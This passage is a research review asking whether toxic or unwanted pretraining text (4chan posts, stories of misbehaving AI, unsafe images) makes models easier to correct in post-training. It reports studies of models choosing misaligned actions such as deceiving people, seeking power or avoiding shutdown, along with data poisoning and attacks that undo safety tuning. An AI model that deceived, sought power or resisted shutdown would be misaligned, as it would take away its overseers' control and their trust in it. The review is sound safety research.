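DPO changes the weights, so an attacker can't simply switch it off, but Lee and colleagues reversed its effect on GPT-2 with a small further change to the weights. Nobody has tried that reversal on the 4chan models or fine-tuned them on harmless data after DPO. The most informative test would be to give the clean and 10% models the same harmless fine-tuning after DPO and then score their toxicity again, because DPO gave the 10% model its clearest advantage on RealToxicityPrompts.

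## Evidence from larger models and other kinds of unwanted content

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment of varying the share of 4chan text with a larger model or another source of toxic text. The direct evidence for a best share of about 10% therefore still comes from the twelve small OLMo runs by Li and colleagues. Evidence about scale comes from experiments that varied other content, such as stories about misbehaving AI systems or unsafe images. In one of these, a much larger model showed the same reversal as the 4chan models, behaving worse before post-training and better after it.

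### Stories about misbehaving AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether training on text about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down makes a model more likely to choose such actions. They call these choices misaligned. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens, roughly 27 times as many as the clean OLMo model. The last 50 billion tokens were a midtraining stage of higher-quality text and some multiple-choice questions.

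For the filtered model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI, which took out 9.3% of the pretraining data. They repeated other documents to keep the corpus the same size. For other models, they kept the unfiltered text and added synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a dilemma and picks the misaligned or the aligned action. These documents made up about 1% of the text when the researchers added them throughout training. Two more models received misaligned stories only in midtraining or only in a short extra stage after it.

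All the models then went through SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. The table shows the percentage of 2,671 two-choice questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns differ only in whether the post-trained model was first told that it was an AI assistant.

| Pretraining text | Base model | Post-trained, no introduction | Post-trained, told it is an AI |
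|---|---|---|---|
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Misaligned stories throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Misaligned stories in midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| Misaligned stories after midtraining only | 73.5 | 45.7 | 47.5 |
| Aligned stories throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 |

Post-training reduced the advantage of filtering but did not remove it. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from about 14 points to 4 without an introduction, and to just under 10 when the model was told it was an AI.

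A base model exposed to added misaligned stories throughout training chose misaligned actions more often than the unfiltered one, but after post-training it chose them less often than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. On 1,503 further questions, for which the researchers had generated no stories, the exposed and unfiltered base models both chose the misaligned action about 40% of the time. After post-training, the exposed model chose it 19.0% of the time, compared with 24.6% for the filtered model and 29.2% for the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that the 4chan study may explain this, because early exposure could make unwanted behaviour easier to target in post-training.

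The ordinary corpus gave a worse final result than either the filtered corpus or the one with extra stories. The C4 and 4chan studies together suggest the same pattern, but here it appears within one study, with the same architecture and post-training. The three results still don't form a proper dose curve, because the filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as unfavourable text, whereas the added stories all described specific bad decisions.

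#### Doubts about the parallel

The researchers generated the stories from the test questions, with an average of 2,780 misaligned stories per question. Each story also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so a model trained on them learned about both options and the difference between them. Abusive posts on 4chan's /pol/ board don't usually include a polite alternative, and this difference probably matters.

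Post-training may also explain only part of the exposed model's improvement. The model's misalignment rate dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned stories hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this. The model began practising multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so it may have been learning how to take the test. The cost of pretraining also limited the researchers to one run per corpus, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between random seeds.

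The late additions show why a large reduction is weak evidence that a model is easier to correct. Post-training lowered the misalignment rate by 28 points in the model that received the stories last, more than in the model that received them throughout. But the late model started with a much higher rate and still finished worse than the unfiltered one. It had also received only 500 million tokens of stories, versus about 5.5 billion for the model exposed throughout, so either the timing or the amount could explain the difference. Until someone tests the two separately, the result is a reason to be wary of adding toxic text to a nearly finished model in the hope of making it easier to detoxify.

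Even if the reversal is real, a developer would have done better with aligned stories, which brought the final rate down to about 13%, half the rate with misaligned stories. Many of the aligned stories describe an AI that considers the harmful action before rejecting it, so they expose the model to some bad behaviour without presenting it as something to imitate.

### Unsafe images in graded doses

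Image generators provide the nearest equivalent to the graded 4chan mixtures. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on about 8 million captioned images and varied the share that a safety classifier had flagged for content such as nudity, violence or hate. The classifier flagged 1.2% of the original collection. They removed the flagged images for one model and duplicated them for others.

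They then fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive images that none of four safety classifiers had flagged. The table shows the percentage of generated images that the main classifier rated unsafe.

| Unsafe share of training images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6 | 25.3 | 8.7 |
| 1.2% | 20.6 | 26.6 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 25.5 | 29.9 | 4.4 |
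| 9.6% | 26.4 | 32.2 | 5.8 |

These rates are high because 9,000 of the 10,000 test prompts were attempts to obtain unsafe images. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1% of the images were unsafe regardless of the training data.

Fine-tuning on safe images made every model less safe. The rate of unsafe output rose most for the model trained without unsafe images, but that model still had the lowest rate afterward. There was no U-shaped curve like that of the steered OLMo models. The gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated model narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9. By contrast, the clean OLMo model was 15 points ahead of the 10% model on RealToxicityPrompts before SFT on general instructions and slightly behind it afterward.

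The comparison is limited because the fine-tuning aimed to make images more beautiful, not safer. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that it raised the unsafe rate by making the images more realistic, which would also make unsafe ones easier to recognise. The experiment shows that a difference in pretraining data can survive unrelated fine-tuning. It doesn't show which model would respond best to steering or to preference pairs that favour safe images, so it doesn't test the 4chan hypothesis.

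The image results also carry over least well to hateful content, the category most like toxic text. The unsafe share of the training data correlated strongly with how often the models produced nudity and sexual content, but not significantly with how often they produced hateful or humiliating images. The researchers think that a model has to be trained on images of nudity to draw it, while hatefulness depends more on context, which the image model gets from a separate text encoder. That encoder was already trained and stayed fixed, so removing images couldn't remove whatever it had learned about hate.

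### Dangerous knowledge

In larger models, filtering has worked best when the target is technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9-billion-parameter models trained without text on biological threats resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on that subject. That protection is much more durable than refusals that a few thousand harmless training examples can undo. But an attacker in that test has to teach the model facts it never learned, and writing abuse requires no such facts. The result is therefore a good reason to filter out dangerous science, but weak evidence of how long a model filtered for toxicity would avoid writing abuse.

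### What changes in larger models

Some of these effects hardly depend on model size. When Friedrich and colleagues tripled their image model to 3.6 billion parameters, the unsafe rate was 16.3% with no unsafe training images and 19.7% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, compared with 16.6% and 20.6% for the smaller model. They didn't train the larger model on the 5% or 9.6% mixtures, so it provides no evidence about doses near the 4chan optimum.

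Detoxification may get harder as models grow. The *IF-Guide* results weakly suggest this, although Coalson and colleagues weren't studying it. Their ordinary Pythia models were about equally toxic before DPO, but DPO reduced the share of toxic outputs by 41% in the 160-million-parameter model, 30% in the 410-million one and 27% in the 1-billion one. If the trend continues, larger models have more to gain from anything that makes DPO work better. But the trend rests on three small models, each trained on only a billion distinct tokens, and different DPO settings might flatten it.

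Larger models may also pick up unwanted behaviour from less data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that when 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters were fine-tuned, the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily, even from very little harmful data. If the same holds in pretraining, a given share of 4chan text would make a large base model more toxic than a small one, and detoxification would have more to undo. The result may not carry over, though, because fine-tuning puts the harmful examples at the end of training, where the AI stories did far more damage than when they were spread throughout.

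An effect that barely shows in a small model can also be large in a bigger one. Minder and colleagues tested their moral comments on dilemmas in which one option was risky, such as hiding fabricated results from a drug trial. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the comments improved the model's choices by about 2 points over standard pretraining. In a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the improvement was about 18 points. On attacks, by contrast, the difference between adding the comments early and adding them late stayed about the same. The researchers increased the model and the corpus together, so it's unclear which mattered. Either way, results from half-a-billion or one-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens could understate the effect of toxic text as easily as overstate it.

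#### Meta's experience with Llama 2

The largest models for which a developer has made a similar claim are those in *Llama 2*, with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta said that lighter filtering reduced the number of examples needed for safety tuning, which is close to what Li and colleagues later proposed. But Meta said this to support its decision not to filter, and did not run a controlled comparison of filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. Meta also saw toxicity rise in its base models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, and suggested that a larger corpus or a different mix of sources might be responsible.

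Even if Meta was right, its experience only supports leaving the web's ordinary level of abuse in the training data, which is a milder policy than the 4chan study supports. It is not evidence about whether adding more would help.

### Why 10% need not be the best share elsewhere

The same percentage amounts to far more text in a larger corpus. Ten per cent of a 20-billion-token corpus is 2 billion tokens, while ten per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 1 trillion, or 500 times as much.

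A developer couldn't get a trillion tokens from the same source. The /pol/ collection has 134.5 million posts, so each would have to average about 7,400 tokens. The largest OLMo mixture contained about 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan text, which would have to be repeated nearly 180 times to reach a trillion. Collecting abuse from many other sites instead would also change the topics, slang and form of the text.

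Suppose instead that the number of toxic tokens matters. The 10% OLMo mixture contained two billion tokens of 4chan text, which would be 0.02% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Meta's classifier flagged 0.2% of the documents in Llama 2's English text as toxic. At that rate, and if toxic documents are of average length, the larger corpus would already contain about 20 billion toxic tokens, ten times as many as the 4chan text supplied. So depending on whether the proportion or the number matters, the same experiment could imply that the developer should add a trillion tokens of toxic text or none.

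#### Evidence for the share

Friedrich and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of their number. They put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of 8 million, where they made up 1.2%, and into one of 1 million. The model trained on the larger collection had an unsafe rate of 20.6%, and the other had a rate of 26.2%. When they kept the share at 1.2% but cut the whole collection to 1 million images, the rate was 21.5%, which was not significantly different from 20.6%. Doubling the length of training with a 0.6% share doubled the number of unsafe images the model processed, but its unsafe rate only rose from 18.4% to 18.8%.

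There is similar evidence about how a model responds to later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and a second copy on 500 million tokens of safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. Both copies then went through the same SFT, after which they refused harmful requests about equally often. Both then went through the same DPO.

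DPO reduced refusals by 24 points in the copy trained on safety text and by 32 points in the other. The researchers then repeated the comparison from later checkpoints, adding 500 million tokens of text each time. The table shows how many points smaller the drop was with safety text, on a slightly larger set of prompts.

| Training before the added text | Added text relative to earlier training | Refusal saved, in points |
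|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

The amount of safety text was the same each time, so it can't explain the decline by itself. A model that has already trained for longer may be harder to change. The researchers also tried adding less text at the earliest checkpoint. The effect was still clear with 50 million tokens, or about 0.1%, but almost disappeared with 5 million.

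This evidence comes from adding criticism of harmful text at the very end of pretraining, and it may not apply to raw abuse mixed in from the start. Position mattered a great deal, since most of the protection was gone after Lu and colleagues followed the safety text with another 500 million tokens of web text.

The researchers also used UltraFeedback for DPO, as Li and colleagues did, and found that models that behaved almost identically after SFT could diverge under DPO. This makes it less surprising that exposure to 4chan text had a large effect with DPO and almost none with SFT, which was the 4chan study's strongest result outside steering. But the same preference data that made the exposed OLMo models less toxic made the researchers' models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. A low toxicity score after this kind of DPO is therefore not evidence that a model has become safer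 in other ways.

#### Evidence for the number

The findings on factual knowledge suggest that the number of examples matters more than their share of the corpus, because the threshold at which Merullo and colleagues could reliably edit a relation was a count of how often its subjects and objects appeared together.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible if the share of toxic text determines how readily a base model writes abuse, because the model imitates the proportions of its corpus, while the number of toxic examples determines how clearly the model represents toxicity. In that case, the best share of toxic text should fall as corpora grow. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would see plenty of toxic examples at the web's ordinary rate, so adding 4chan text would mostly make the base model more toxic.

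The AI stories loosely fit this idea. They produced a reversal at only about 1% of the corpus, but the corpus was so large that this came to about 5.5 billion tokens, nearly the same amount as the 4chan text in the largest OLMo mixture. Tice and colleagues tried no other share over all of training, so a smaller one might have worked as well or better.

#### Room for separate directions

Wider models also need the supposed benefit less if it comes from reducing entanglement. The most overlap that geometry can force between a model's features falls from about 0.03 at a width of 1,024 to 0.008 at a width of 16,384, so the wider model has far more room to separate toxicity from other concepts. It may also need fewer examples to do so, since Merullo and colleagues' threshold was about a quarter as high for OLMo-7B as for OLMo-1B.

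On this reasoning, a large model trained on ordinary web text could already have a toxicity direction as clean as the one the small OLMo model learned from 4chan posts, in which case extra exposure would help little. The reversal in the 6.9-billion-parameter models casts some doubt on that prediction, because they were several times larger than OLMo-1B and extra exposure still seemed to help. Measuring entanglement in those models would be an easy next step, because the researchers have released them and they differ only in their text about AI.
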